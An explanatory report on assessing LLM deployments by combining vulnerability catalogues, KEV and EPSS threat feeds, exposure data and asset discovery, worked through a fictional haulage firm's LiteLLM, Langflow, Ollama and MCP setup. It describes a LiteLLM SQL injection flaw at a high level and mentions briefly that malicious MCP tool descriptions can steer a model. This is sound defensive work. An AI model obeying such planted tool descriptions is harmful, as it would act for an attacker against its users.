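# How vulnerability catalogues, threat feeds and exposure data are combined to assess LLM deployments

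## What must be known about an LLM deployment to judge its risk?

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on a very large body of text to answer or continue the text it receives. Companies use LLMs to summarise documents, write code and answer customers, and usually run them with other software. A server loads the model and takes requests over a network. Other programs forward requests to outside providers or let the model search a database. Most of these programs need stored passwords and keys. An "LLM deployment" is the model in use, together with the software, data, credentials and tools connected to it.

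Security teams have long protected networked software by listing what they run, looking up each product in public catalogues of flaws, and fixing the worst flaws first. Vendors have now adapted this routine to LLM deployments and combine it with data on which flaws attackers use and which machines attackers can reach.

*Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons why conventional scanners do badly on LLM software. Much of the software is too new to appear in the older databases that scanners use to recognise products. Its version numbers are also irregular. The model server llama.cpp, for example, labels its builds with codes such as b7824, which a scanner cannot easily compare with a version number like 2.3.1. Finally, the most serious risks are often missing logins and leaked keys, which scanners built for ordinary websites do not look for. The team works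 at Tencent and built a free scanner, AI-Infra-Guard, to address these problems, so it has some interest in showing that conventional scanners fall short.

### The software around the model

Fenmoor Freight is a fictional haulage broker with eighty staff, none of whom work mainly on security. It has an Ollama server, a LiteLLM gateway, a Langflow builder, an agent with one MCP server, and a subscription to a hosted model. Each is an AI asset, meaning a part of the deployment that someone has to track, and has a different value to an attacker.

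Ollama is a model server, software that loads a model and answers requests over a network. Fenmoor runs it on an office machine with a graphics processor to summarise delivery notes that it would rather not send outside. An attacker's obvious motive is to run jobs on that processor, since graphics processors are expensive. Yang and colleagues add that an intruder can copy the models on an open server or tamper with them. None of this requires a bug, because anyone who can reach a server that doesn't require a login can use it.

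The gateway, LiteLLM, holds more valuable data because it keeps the keys for all of a firm's model providers in one database. A thief with those keys can spend the firm's money with every provider and learn which other AI services the firm uses. LiteLLM gives a firm one interface to many providers' models. According to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)*, firms adopt it to avoid dependence on one vendor, manage keys and costs in one place, and switch models without rewriting their code. Fenmoor runs version 1.83.4 on a rented cloud machine, open to the internet so that staff can use it from home.

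Langflow is an agent platform, meaning software for building workflows in which a model calls tools. Such platforms often run code as part of their normal work, and a flaw in one can let an attacker run code too. CSA Singapore's *Active exploitation of Critical Vulnerability in IBM Langflow OSS* describes a flaw in versions 1.0.0 to 1.10.0 that let an attacker without a login run any code on a default installation. Fenmoor has version 1.10.0 on its office network. The workflows call models through the gateway, so the Langflow machine stores a gateway key, and anyone who controls that machine also has the key.

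An agent is a model that chooses and calls tools by itself to complete a task. Fenmoor's agent answers questions about shipments using data from an MCP server, a program that offers tools to a model through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol. This server looks up bookings and customers' addresses, so an attacker who gains control of it gets that data. The server has ordinary software bugs, as Yang and colleagues point out, but it also has a weakness that older software lacks. The model reads each tool's description as trusted text, so a malicious description can steer what the model does, and no vulnerability catalogue can list every such risk.

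The provider runs the hosted model, so Fenmoor has no server to patch for it. Fenmoor does have a key to the model, which is stored in its gateway, LiteLLM. A security team that wants to protect the subscription therefore has to look mainly at LiteLLM.

### Four questions

To judge the risk of each of these assets, the tools combine information on what is running, which published flaws it has, whether attackers use those flaws, and whether they can reach the asset.

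A tool outside the machine can often identify what is running on it with a fingerprint, a rule that recognises a product from what it sends back over the network. AI-Infra-Guard's fingerprint for Dify, another agent platform, matches the word "Dify" in the web page's title or a particular icon. Judging the risk also requires knowing the product's version, because most flaws affect only some versions.

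Published flaws usually have a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) identifier, such as CVE-2026-42208, which lets people match records of the same vulnerability across tools and catalogues. Many entries also have a CVSS score, from 0 to 10, for the flaw's severity. The score is based on how hard an attack is, what access it requires, and how much it damages the system's secrecy, integrity and availability. A finding is a tool's report that a particular asset has a particular weakness.

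A flaw's severity score doesn't show whether anyone is exploiting it. The SANS Internet Storm Center, a group that monitors attacks, argues that a flaw scoring 9.8 in obscure software that nobody attacks is less dangerous in practice than one scoring 6.5 that ransomware gangs are using. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a public list of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV). CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* sets three conditions for an entry: a CVE identifier, reliable evidence of real attacks, and a clear remedy such as an update.

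KEV lists vulnerabilities that attackers have already exploited. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers somewhere will exploit a CVE in the next 30 days. Its scores are updated daily, and each comes with a percentile. GitHub (2024) gives the example of a score of 90.534% at the 95th percentile, which means that the CVE has about a nine in ten chance of being exploited in that period and scores higher than 95% of other vulnerabilities. Because the estimate covers attacks anywhere in the world, it is the same for a bank as for Fenmoor.

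KEV and EPSS are both threat feeds, meaning regularly updated data on what attackers are doing or are likely to do. Commercial feeds contain more information. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) describes threat intelligence as including information on attackers, their methods and the traces they leave.

The last question concerns exposure, the degree to which people who should not be able to reach an asset can do so, especially from the open internet. CERT/CC's *HOW TO USE THE CISA RESPONSE TIMELINE SSVC DECISION TREE* reduces this to whether unauthenticated or untrusted parties can reach the asset over a public network, yes or no. Physical location makes no difference, so a server in a locked office is exposed if the router lets untrusted parties connect to it.

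A firm can download much of the information it needs to judge the risk of an LLM deployment. Outsiders publish lists of flaws, scores for them and evidence of attacks, all of which are the same for everyone. But Fenmoor has to find out for itself which version it runs and what its router lets through.

### The join for one gateway

The flaw in Fenmoor's gateway is a real one, found in LiteLLM versions 1.81.16 to 1.83.6. When these versions check the key sent with a request, they can paste it directly into a database query. A caller could therefore send database commands in place of a key and have the database run them, which is called SQL injection. The attacker needs no valid key, so the gateway's own login doesn't prevent the attack. OSV's *GHSA-r75f-5x8p-qvmc* (2026), an entry in an open vulnerability database, scores the flaw 9.8 under CVSS version 3.1 and 9.3 under version 4.0. Two scores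 for the same flaw can therefore reflect different CVSS versions rather than a disagreement about the facts.

Security Affairs' *CVE-2026-42208* quotes the security company Sysdig, which saw the first attempted attack 36 hours and seven minutes after the advisory entered the global database. It targeted the three tables that hold the gateway's own keys, the credentials for model providers, and the configuration. Sysdig could count only the traffic it captured, so an earlier attack elsewhere is possible. By 19 November 2026, stack.watch's *SQL Injection via Authorization Header in LiteLLM Proxy (v1.81.16-1.83.6)* (2026) showed an EPSS score of 89.42%, higher than 99.79% of other vulnerabilities.

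On 10 June, CISA (2026) issued BOD 26-04, a directive that sets deadlines for responding to flaws. It binds only US federal civilian agencies, which must start to apply the deadlines on 7 December 2026, but Fenmoor or any other firm can use it as a yardstick. The deadline depends on whether the flaw is in KEV, whether the asset is exposed, whether attackers can automate the attack, and whether success gives them total or only partial control. It does not depend on CVSS or EPSS scores. For the LiteLLM flaw, stack.watch lists the attack as automatable and the impact as total, so the deadline depends on whether the flaw is in KEV and whether the asset is exposed.

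The table below applies CISA's deadlines to Fenmoor's gateway. A question mark means the answer is missing, and the last column treats it as a "no".

| Case | What is running? | Which published flaw? | Do attackers use it? | Can they reach it? | Time to fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All answers present | LiteLLM 1.83.4 | CVE-2026-42208 | Yes, in KEV | Yes | 3 days, and check for a break-in |
| Gateway missing from the inventory | ? | – | – | – | None, because there is no finding |
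| Flaw missing from the catalogue | LiteLLM 1.83.4 | ? | – | Yes | None, because there is no finding |
| No data on attacks | LiteLLM 1.83.4 | CVE-2026-42208 | ? | Yes | 3 days |
| No data on exposure, flaw not yet in KEV | LiteLLM 1.83.4 | CVE-2026-42208 | No | ? | 60 days |

The worst errors come from the blanks on the left. If nobody has recorded the gateway, the report will contain no findings about it, which can be mistaken for a sign that it is safe. If AI-Infra-Guard recognises a product but cannot read its version, however, it reports the product's known flaws to avoid missing any. Fenmoor would therefore get the same warning before and after installing the fix.

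A deployment's risk also depends on its settings. According to OSV, a firm that cannot upgrade at once can switch off the gateway's error logs, which closes the path to the faulty query. A tool that knows only the version number would still report the flaw. *Security Update*, by LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, Dholakia and Jaffer, is more guarded than the scores about how serious the flaw is. It says the practical impact depends on the configuration, network exposure, database permissions and stored data. Dholakia and Jaffer have a product to defend, but their point is fair, because an attacker gains much less from a gateway whose database holds no provider keys.

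Catalogue entries are often missing only because they are late, so a "no" in the KEV column may mean only that CISA has not added the flaw yet. OSV dates the advisory to 24 April 2026, which would put the first attack Sysdig reported early on 26 April. NVD's *CVE-2026-42208 Detail*, the record in the main US vulnerability database, dates from 8 May, and CISA added the flaw to KEV on the same day. For about twelve days after that first attack, a tool that relied on NVD alone had no entry to match, and one that relied on KEV alone had no sign that attacks were under way.

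Without the KEV entry, Fenmoor would still have three days to fix the gateway, but it would have no instruction to look for an intruder. That instruction matters because an update fixes the vulnerability but doesn't stop an intruder from using keys they have already copied.

Exposure affects the deadline less consistently. Before the flaw was added to KEV, exposure alone would have determined whether the deadline was three days or sixty. Now that the flaw is in KEV, CISA's deadline is three days with a forensic check, whether or not the asset faces the internet. Fenmoor could not extend the deadline by taking the gateway offline, although an agency can do so for some other flaws. Fenmoor would still want to know whether the gateway had been exposed, because Dholakia and Jaffer advise reviewing past database queries for any gateway that untrusted networks could reach while it ran an affected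 version.

The firm must determine exposure itself. Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026) notes that CISA publishes KEV status, automation and impact for every CVE, and that exposure is the only other answer an agency needs and the only one it must determine for itself. Tenable sells tools that measure exposure, but CERT/CC makes the same distinction, treating exposure as a property of the asset and the other three as properties of the vulnerability.

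### Products that do the joining

Few teams do this by hand. The products that do it for AI software are called AI security posture management (AI-SPM) and grew out of tools for cloud computing. Cloud security posture management checks a firm's cloud accounts for unsafe settings, and data security posture management tracks where sensitive data is stored. The cloud security company Wiz extended both to AI services and claims credit for the name in *AI Security Posture Management (AI-SPM)*. The launch was in late 2023, and Hughes (2023) described it as recent that December in *Wiz Extends Security Posture Management to Safeguard AI Technology, Configurations*.

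At launch, Wiz offered an inventory of AI services and code libraries, checks for unsafe settings such as a notebook server with a public address, and a map of the routes an attacker could take from a weak point to sensitive data. The map adds the asset's value, which the four questions don't cover. Wiz gives much less weight to a badly configured test model than to a live model with the same mistake and access to sensitive data.

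Other security companies now sell the same thing. Palo Alto Networks' *AI Security Posture Management* advertises a map of models, datasets and agents, and Tenable's *AI security posture management (AI-SPM)* presents the function as part of the company's cloud security platform. These products grew out of cloud security, and Wiz and Tenable offer to cover the AI models, data and services in a customer's cloud accounts. That would include Fenmoor's gateway, which runs on a rented machine, but not the Ollama server in the office, which Fenmoor would need to find some other way.

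## How does a team find the AI software it runs?

Suppose Fenmoor has never listed its five assets and now wants to. An outsider could only probe Fenmoor's internet addresses for fingerprints, but Fenmoor can also log in to its machines, record traffic on its office network, query its cloud account and read its own code. None of these methods finds everything.

The agent and its MCP server are the hardest to trace. Fenmoor installed Ollama, LiteLLM and Langflow from ready-made downloads, but a contractor who has since left wrote the agent and its server in Python. Both run on an office machine in a container, which packages a program with everything it needs, and the machine starts a fresh container every morning.

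### Looking inside each machine

A team can get the fullest list of its AI software by inspecting the machines that run it. A scanner can log in with an administrator's account, or the team can install a small program that reports back regularly. Vendors call this program an agent, but it is unrelated to AI agents, so "sensor" is a clearer word. Either method can read installed programs, code packages and files on disk.

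Tenable's scanner, Nessus, finds AI software with small checks called plugins. Dumont (2024), in *Tracking AI Exposure using Tenable Vulnerability Management (Explore)*, describes plugin 196906, which reports AI programs, code libraries and browser extensions, and plugin 233770, which looks for an installed copy of Ollama. The browser extensions matter because staff can add them without an administrator's permission. Other plugins find MCP servers, either from the way they stream data over the network or from configuration files on disk. Dumont notes that a thorough review needs a valid login or a sensor. Without either, Nessus can use only what a machine sends back over the network.

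An inventory of installed products misses AI software that runs without being installed as a product, such as a script. In *Detecting Shadow AI*, Canale and Soulis (2026) tested this on a Windows laptop with 12 synthetic agents, most of them short scripts that connect to a real model service and run commands. A check for the program names of known AI tools found none of the 12, because Windows lists such a script only as python.exe or another general-purpose program.

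The pair's own free tool, Agent Detector, also checks which online services each program is connected to. It found all 12 agents in most of its five runs and raised no false alarms on nine ordinary workloads. The conditions were favourable because the pair designed both the tool and the test, corrected two of the tool's rules after seeing early results, and scanned within seconds of starting each agent. The tool still missed an agent that had finished before the scan, one that reached its model through an unlisted relay, and one inside WSL 2, a Linux system that runs within Windows.

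At Fenmoor, a logged-in scan of the office machines should find Ollama and Langflow. It would also find LiteLLM if someone remembered to include the rented machine. It is less likely to find the contractor's agent, because it may list the container without looking inside it.

### Watching the network

A passive monitor records traffic and sends nothing itself, so it can cover machines that nobody can log in to. Tenable sells one, Nessus Network Monitor, and Dumont lists it among the tools that detect known flaws in AI software. Many firms also have logs from a proxy, a server that carries staff web traffic, and can match them against a catalogue of online services. Canale and Soulis say Microsoft's catalogue covers more than 31,000 applications and has categories for model providers and MCP servers. Microsoft's discovery tool can't find an application missing from the catalogue.

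Encryption limits what a team can learn from network traffic. A log may show that a laptop connected to a model provider, but it doesn't show which program made the connection, so an approved application and a home-made script look the same. A laptop used at home may not appear in the log at all. A program that calls Ollama on the same machine sends nothing over the network.

Fenmoor's monitor would detect Ollama if other office computers sent it delivery notes to summarise. The gateway hides much of Fenmoor's other AI use from the monitor, even though a firm may install one to bring that use under control. Langflow and the agent call their models through LiteLLM, so the office network carries only connections to Fenmoor's own rented machine. LiteLLM then contacts the model provider from the cloud, where the office monitor can't record it.

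### Querying the cloud account

Cloud providers let a program request a list of everything in a customer's account. The team doesn't have to install anything on the machines, and a new machine appears the next time the program requests the list. Palo Alto Networks' Cortex uses this kind of connection to list models, agents and the addresses that serve them across Amazon's, Microsoft's and Google's clouds and in connected online applications. Wiz does the same for hosted-model services such as Amazon Bedrock.

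The method misses any account that nobody has connected to the tool, and everything in the office. It would show Fenmoor's rented machine, with its size and network address. The tool must also scan the machine's disk to detect that LiteLLM runs there.

Some AI software also arrives inside other products. Wiz's *State of AI in the Cloud 2026* (2026) reports that 68% of organisations running their own models get at least some of them through third-party software. Techzine's *Wiz* adds that 18% get them only that way. Asking developers which models they have deployed would therefore miss some models. The figures are a vendor's, but they come from observation rather than a questionnaire. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Wiz analysed configuration data from hundreds of thousands of cloud environments during 2025 and calls its results lower bounds.

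These counts depend on what "AI software" includes. Wiz reports on its summary page that 90% of organisations run self-hosted models. SiliconANGLE applies the 90% to self-hosted AI software of any kind and gives 63% for self-hosted models. A firm that has only an AI code library on a server could count towards the larger figure.

### Reading code and container images

A team can also list AI software before anyone runs it. Free tools such as Syft and Trivy read a project's files, or the image a container starts from, and list the packages they find. The result is a software bill of materials (SBOM), an inventory in a standard format that other tools can read.

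Researchers have measured the accuracy of these lists better than that of any other discovery method. Accuracy depends heavily on whether the project has a lock file, which records the exact version of every package. In a test described in *A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management* (2025), Syft and Trivy listed all 1,997 Python packages when given lock files. *Mind the Gap* (2026) reports that both tools produce an empty list without one. Across the projects in that study, Syft found 43.8% of JavaScript packages and 100% of Rust packages, while Trivy found 32.7% and 83.9%.

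Python matters most for Fenmoor, because LiteLLM, Langflow and the contractor's agent are all written in it. *Beyond Compliance* (2026) compared the inventory tool built into GitHub, the code-hosting site, with lists made by hand. On average across Python projects, GitHub's tool found 57.3% of the real packages, and only 33.7% of the packages it listed were real. Where it named a package correctly, it gave the right version 21.6% of the time, which is the most damaging of these results for matching packages to known flaws.

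The tools are only part of the problem, because developers often don't specify package versions. *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap* (2026) found that 74.4% of the packages detected in the projects it examined had no explicit version. A developer can request "litellm" without a version number and get whichever release is newest that day.

These differences affect the list of flaws. *Software Dark Matter* (2026) cites an experiment in which nine tools examined the same application and reported between 17 and 332 vulnerable packages. The tools used different sources of vulnerability data, so inventory errors explain only part of that range. *SBOMproof* (2025) found that the choice of tools also changes the number and type of issues reported for operating-system packages in containers.

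For Fenmoor, code analysis is the best way to find the agent and its MCP server, if someone still has the contractor's code. It would not show whether that code is running or on which machine. It would also miss the three products Fenmoor downloaded, unless the team also analysed their container images or installed files.

### AI bills of materials

An ordinary software bill of materials (SBOM) lists code packages, and an AI bill of materials adds the model and often its training data. The two dominant formats are CycloneDX, from the software security non-profit OWASP, and SPDX, from the Linux Foundation.

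CycloneDX has covered AI models since version 1.5 in June 2023, and version 1.7 followed in October 2025, according to OWASP CycloneDX. The standards body Ecma International published a second edition of the standard in December 2025. The project announced version 2.0 for autumn 2026 and expected Ecma to approve it that December. Version 2.0 can record which tools an agent may call, where a person must approve its actions, and what the agent has done.

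SPDX is moving more slowly. In January, SPDX (2026) issued a first release candidate of version 3.1, for testing only. *What's new in SPDX 3.1* (Bennet, 2026) lists updated profiles for AI and datasets and a new one for services. By mid-October, SPDX's *News & Announcements* (2026) had no announcement of a final version, and a newly listed tool still produced output in version 3.0.1.

Suppose Fenmoor's Ollama server runs Qwen-7B, a model from Alibaba Cloud. A short CycloneDX record of it, together with the hosted model, could look like this:

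```json
{
  "bomFormat": "CycloneDX",
  "specVersion": "1.7",
  "components": [{
    "name": "Qwen/Qwen-7B",
    "type": "machine-learning-model",
    "version": "ef3c5c9c57b252f3149c1408daf4d649ec8b6c85",
    "purl": "pkg:huggingface/Qwen/Qwen-7B@ef3c5c9c57b252f3149c1408daf4d649ec8b6c85"
  }],
  "services": [{
    "name": "Hosted model subscription",
    "authenticated": true,
    "x-trust-boundary": true
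  }],
  "compositions": [{ "aggregate": "incomplete" }]
}
```

The package URL, or "purl", is an identifier that different tools can match. It gives the model's source (here the model-sharing site Hugging Face), name and version. OWASP CycloneDX's *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML-BOM* recommends using a commit hash, which identifies one exact state of the model's files, as the version. Two hashes show whether two copies are the same, but not which is newer, so a scanner can't test whether a model is older than a version with the fix.

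The hosted model appears as a service because Fenmoor has no copy of it. The last two service fields record that it requires a login and that data leaves Fenmoor's control. The final line marks the inventory as incomplete, which CycloneDX allows so that readers don't take a missing entry as proof that the software is absent.

Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, generated bills of materials for 97,940 public models, each with more than 100 downloads. The average completeness score was 54.3 out of 100. The low score matters less for vulnerability matching, because every bill had the model's name, version and package URL. Most of the gaps were in documentation such as limitations and training data, where the average was 19.5%. The score counts whether a field has any content, without checking that the content is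 true.

Software can fill some gaps. AIGen, for example, uses a language model to draft SPDX records from a project's code. In a test on eight projects, *AIGen* (2026) rated 91% of 124 fields good or perfect, but the model occasionally invented content. Readers therefore need to know how a bill of materials was produced. In July 2026, CISA and agencies from several other countries set out a new baseline in *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026). According to GRC Report's *CISA Updates Software Bill of Materials Guidance to Expand Supply Chain Transparency*, the baseline covers AI software and online services, and a bill should state which tool made it and in what context.

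A bill of materials lists components but doesn't find them, so Fenmoor would have an entry for Ollama's model only after a person or a tool had found the model and added it.

### Unapproved tools and hosted models

Staff also use AI tools without asking, which the security trade calls shadow AI. Canale and Soulis cite a 2025 global survey of 48,000 people, in which 44% of employees said they had used AI in ways that broke their employer's rules and 61% had avoided revealing their use. A questionnaire to Fenmoor's eighty staff would therefore probably miss some of the AI tools they use.

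Security products have begun to look for these tools on laptops. Microsoft's Defender, for instance, identifies AI agents from their running processes, but Canale and Soulis note that it works from a list of named products. It would miss an employee's own script. Rules based only on behaviour can instead flag programs that aren't agents. Canale and Soulis tested a rule that flags any program that has a secure internet connection and runs commands, and it flagged all three ordinary scripts they had built to behave like agents.

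Vendors often cite surveys to show how much organisations overlook. Wiz's article on AI-SPM states that 25% of organisations don't know which AI services they run. The figure comes from Wiz's *AI Security Readiness*, for which Wiz and Gatepoint Research surveyed 100 cloud and security professionals, a quarter of whom said they didn't know what was running. THE Journal's *AI Security Controls Lag Behind Adoption of AI Cloud Services* (2025) reports that the respondents worked at 96 organisations.

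So the figure rests on about 25 people's answers, and an engineer who doesn't know may have a colleague who does. Even a random sample of 100 would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points. The figure could also be too low, because respondents who think their list is complete may be wrong. Another vendor, which Canale and Soulis cite, estimated that security teams see roughly a third of their organisation's AI, but it studied customers of its own discovery product. Independent researchers could test discovery products by planting known assets in real organisations and counting how many each product found. Canale and Soulis's laptop test is a small version of this, and the SBOM studies do something similar for code packages, but neither gives a completeness figure for a whole firm.

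A hosted model leaves different traces, such as an account, an invoice, a key, and a setting that tells a program where to send requests. Agent Detector reads these settings on Windows. It records the server's name and that a key exists, but does not copy the key. At Fenmoor, the gateway's list of providers is the better place to look. A subscription that an employee pays for separately would not be on that list, so Fenmoor would have to find it from the laptop, the proxy log or an expense claim.

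The table shows what each method could find at Fenmoor.

| Method | Ollama server | LiteLLM gateway | Langflow builder | Agent and MCP server | Hosted model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logged-in scan or sensor | Yes | Yes, if it covers the rented machine | Yes | The container, perhaps not its contents | No |
| Office network monitor | If other machines call it | Only as an address that staff contact | If staff open it from other machines | Only if its traffic to the gateway stands out | No |
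| Cloud account query | No | The machine, and LiteLLM if the tool reads the disk | No | No | Only if Fenmoor buys it through that account |
| Analysis of Fenmoor's own code | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Gateway's list of providers | No | No | No | No | Yes |

A logged-in scan, the contractor's code and the gateway's settings would together cover all five. Fenmoor would still need the cloud query to find a rented machine that everyone had forgotten.

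### Merging the records

A team that uses several methods will get several records of the same asset. The cloud provider lists Fenmoor's gateway as a machine with an instance number and a public address. A sensor reports a computer name and LiteLLM 1.83.4. A web scanner reports a LiteLLM page at the public address. If the team counts these as three assets, it will get three sets of findings and may close only one.

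A tool merges these records by looking for an identifier they share. The instance number is a strong one because it belongs to a single machine and a sensor can usually read it. The address is weaker because a cloud provider can give it to another customer later. The tool then chooses the best source for each fact, such as the sensor for the version and the outside scanner for exposure. It should also keep the source and date of each value in case two sources conflict. CycloneDX has a field for this called a citation.

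One product can also leave many records on a single machine. On their test laptop, Canale and Soulis found the coding agent Claude Code as a running program, a launcher script, a code package and two versions of an editor extension. Agent Detector merges such evidence into one finding for each tool and user. This keeps duplicate records from inflating the count of tools, but a vulnerability scanner would still have to check the two extension versions separately.

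Short-lived containers can be missed or counted repeatedly. A periodic scan can miss a container that runs for only a few minutes. In the laptop test, about one scan in three detected an agent that connected only intermittently. If every container found gets its own entry in the register, Fenmoor's agent will have about thirty entries after a month, because each morning's container has a new identifier. The usual remedy is to register the image once and record each container as another sighting of it.

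Product names and folders change too. Agent Detector once reported leftovers of GitHub's command-line Copilot on a laptop that didn't have it, because another version of Copilot had started using the same folder. A new name can split one product into two entries or stop a rule from matching it.

The merged records usually end up in an asset register, which large firms call a configuration management database. ServiceNow's *Exploring AI Security Exposure Management* (2026) describes a connector that imports AI inventory into this register from other companies' tools. Separate connections import vulnerabilities, unsafe settings and the results of simulated attacks. ServiceNow creates a finding for a model flaw only when it can match the flaw to a model already in the register. If nobody had registered Fenmoor's copy of Qwen-7B, ServiceNow would create no finding for it, even if an outside tool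 had reported a flaw.

Teams using ServiceNow assign repairs according to severity and who owns the asset, so a missing owner can delay a repair even when the finding is correct. An SBOM's supplier field can't replace the owner record because it names whoever supplied the software, and every tool tested in *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap* filled it in correctly less than 20% of the time. The records for Fenmoor's agent lead at best to the contractor's old account, so a manager has to decide who will fix the agent.

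## Who catalogues vulnerabilities in AI systems, and what gets an entry?

Once Fenmoor's register shows that the gateway is LiteLLM 1.83.4, the firm can look up the published flaws in that version. A flaw appears in a catalogue only after someone has found it, reported it and written it up. Nobody will do that for the contractor's agent, because only Fenmoor runs it. LiteLLM and Langflow have entries in several catalogues, which copy much of their information from one another but don't all update at the same time.

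### From a report to an entry

People who find a flaw usually tell the software's maker privately, so that the maker can prepare a fix before attackers learn of it. A CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) then gives the flaw a CVE identifier. MITRE, a US non-profit, maintains the CVE Program for CISA and delegates the assignment of identifiers to CNAs, of which there were about 120 in 2020 (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*, 2020). GitHub is a CNA, so maintainers of open-source projects hosted there can request identifiers from it. MITRE handles disputes (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, 2024).

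The CNA publishes a record with the identifier and a description. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), run by the standards agency NIST, copies the record within about an hour. NIST's analysts may then add details, which they call enrichment. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NIST's Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026), they score the flaw's severity, collect references, classify the underlying mistake, and list the affected products and versions in a form that software can read. They classify the mistake using the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), in which SQL injection, the mistake in LiteLLM, is CWE-89.

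The product list takes the most time. It uses Common Platform Enumeration (CPE), a naming scheme in which Fenmoor's gateway could be `cpe:2.3:a:litellm:litellm:1.83.4:*:*:*:*:*:*:*`. Many scanners look for these names, so they can miss a flaw if its record is accurate but has no CPE name. Analysts need longer when a product isn't yet in NIST's dictionary of names, which is probably common with new AI software.

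GitHub's advisory database and OSV identify an open-source package by its name and the public registry that distributes it, instead of by CPE. For example, they list LiteLLM as "litellm" on PyPI, the main registry for Python. OSV gathers advisories from many sources into one format. Its entry for the LiteLLM flaw keeps GitHub's identifier, GHSA-r75f-5x8p-qvmc, and links it to the CVE.

| Catalogue | Who runs it | How it names the product | What it adds for a scanner |
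|---|---|---|---|
| CVE List | MITRE, for CISA | In the CNA's words | An identifier that other catalogues share |
| NVD | NIST | CPE | Severity, type of mistake, references and affected versions, for some flaws |
| GitHub Advisory Database | GitHub | Package and registry | Affected package versions, severity and type of mistake |
| OSV | Google | Usually package and registry | Advisories from many sources in one format |

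The NVD published its record of the LiteLLM flaw two weeks after the advisory. The NVD normally copies a CVE record within an hour, so most of the delay probably occurred before the CNA published the record. Other delays are harder to measure because many CVE records have the wrong publication time. The errors come from an old system that MITRE plans to retire in 2027, according to *MITRE Acknowledges Inaccurate Publication Timestamps in 87% of Its Recent CVE Records* (Gooding, 2026).

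GitHub's database can also lag. Earlier research cited in *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues, 2026) shows that GitHub's own review can delay an advisory. A tool that reads several catalogues is less affected by a delay in any one of them.

### Enrichment in late 2026

NIST's analysts generally kept up with new CVEs until February 2024, when the contract that paid for them lapsed. By June the backlog was about 13,000 CVEs, and NIST promised to clear it by the end of September. The Office of Inspector General calculates that this would have required about 6,200 records a month, but NIST never processed more than 5,000. The backlog passed 27,000 by the end of 2025.

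In April 2026 NIST stopped trying to enrich every CVE in the NVD. NIST (2026) explains that the database still lists them all, but analysts add details only to those that meet certain criteria. According to SC Media, the CVEs that qualify are those listed in KEV, those in software that the federal government uses, and those in software classed as critical. NIST also moved unenriched records from before March 2026 into a "Not Scheduled" category. A smaller backlog after these changes could therefore reflect the new labels rather than extra work by analysts.

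The number of new CVEs then grew faster than forecasters expected. In May the inspectors projected more than 60,000 for the year. By 18 September the total had passed 67,000, and one forecast for the full year was 96,000, according to Mascellino (2026) in *CISA Charts New "Quality Era" for Global CVE Program*. The tracking site CVE.ICU counted 97,664 by the morning of 14 November, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025, as Cornelißen (2026) reports in *100.000 CVEs*. Counts vary by source, and the security company VulnCheck had already counted 100,222 by the previous afternoon.

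Either total works out to more than 9,000 new CVEs a month. By the end of 2025, NIST had never enriched more than 5,000 in a month, and even at that rate it would have covered only about half of them.

These figures cover all kinds of software, and AI has contributed mainly by helping people find flaws. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to searches that use AI. Anthropic's bug-finding programme, Glasswing, accounts for little of it. VulnCheck credited the company with 442 CVEs by 9 November, about 0.5% of the year's total.

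Suppose a researcher publishes a flaw in a little-known MCP server. If nobody has reported attacks and no federal agency uses the software, the flaw probably meets none of NIST's criteria. The NVD would list it, but perhaps without a CPE name, in which case a scanner that relies on those names would miss it. GitHub might still publish the affected package versions. Anyone can email NIST to ask it to enrich a CVE, but they would already have to know that the CVE mattered to them.

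CISA can't fill this gap. Its own enrichment programme, Vulnrichment, supplies severity scores and the assessments of automation and impact that CISA uses to set its deadlines, but it stopped adding CPE names in December 2024, partly because they took so long to prepare. That left NIST as the only government source of CPE names.

The loss of NIST's severity scores matters less. NIST no longer routinely scores a flaw that the CNA has already scored, and by August 2025 nearly 80% of the CVE Program's participants included scores. A second score may also add less than it seems. Three specialists at the Office of Inspector General scored a random sample of flaws, with two people scoring each one, and they chose identical CVSS answers for only 8 of 69 flaws. They may have agreed on the rough severity more often, since different answers can produce similar scores.

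NIST aims to finish enriching the records of flaws listed in KEV within one business day. The inspectors found that it took longer than one weekday for 34% of the 226 flaws that joined KEV between February 2024 and December 2025 and still needed analysis.

NIST and CISA are still working out what to change. In August NIST published 30 questions about modernising the NVD, as Poireault (2026) reports in *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization*. NIST asked whether today's identifiers, product names and severity scores are good enough, according to ANSI's *Modernizing the National Vulnerability Database for the AI Era* (2026), and accepted replies until 13 October. CISA's framework for better CVE records, published in September, proposes measuring how many records meet defined quality criteria and how many later need correction. Mascellino notes that the framework sets no targets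 or deadlines.

### Collections made for AI

Several organisations keep separate collections about AI. The 2026 version of *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready*, by Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues, compares nine of them, with counts as of July 2026. The table shows the four that security teams are most likely to encounter.

| Collection | What an entry describes | Entries | Links to CVEs |
|---|---|---|---|
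| AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) | A weakness or failure in a model, dataset or system, including bias | More than 1,500 | Yes |
| AI Incident Database | Harm or near-harm involving an AI system | More than 1,500 | No |
| MITRE ATLAS | A case study of an attack and the attacker's methods | 31 | Yes |
| huntr | A reproducible security flaw that a finder has submitted | More than 2,300 | Yes |

Counts of AVID's entries differ. In March 2026 Krawczyk and colleagues counted only 40 vulnerabilities and 10 reports visible on its website. Bieringer and colleagues may have used AVID's downloadable data instead, and AVID may also have grown in the months between the two counts.

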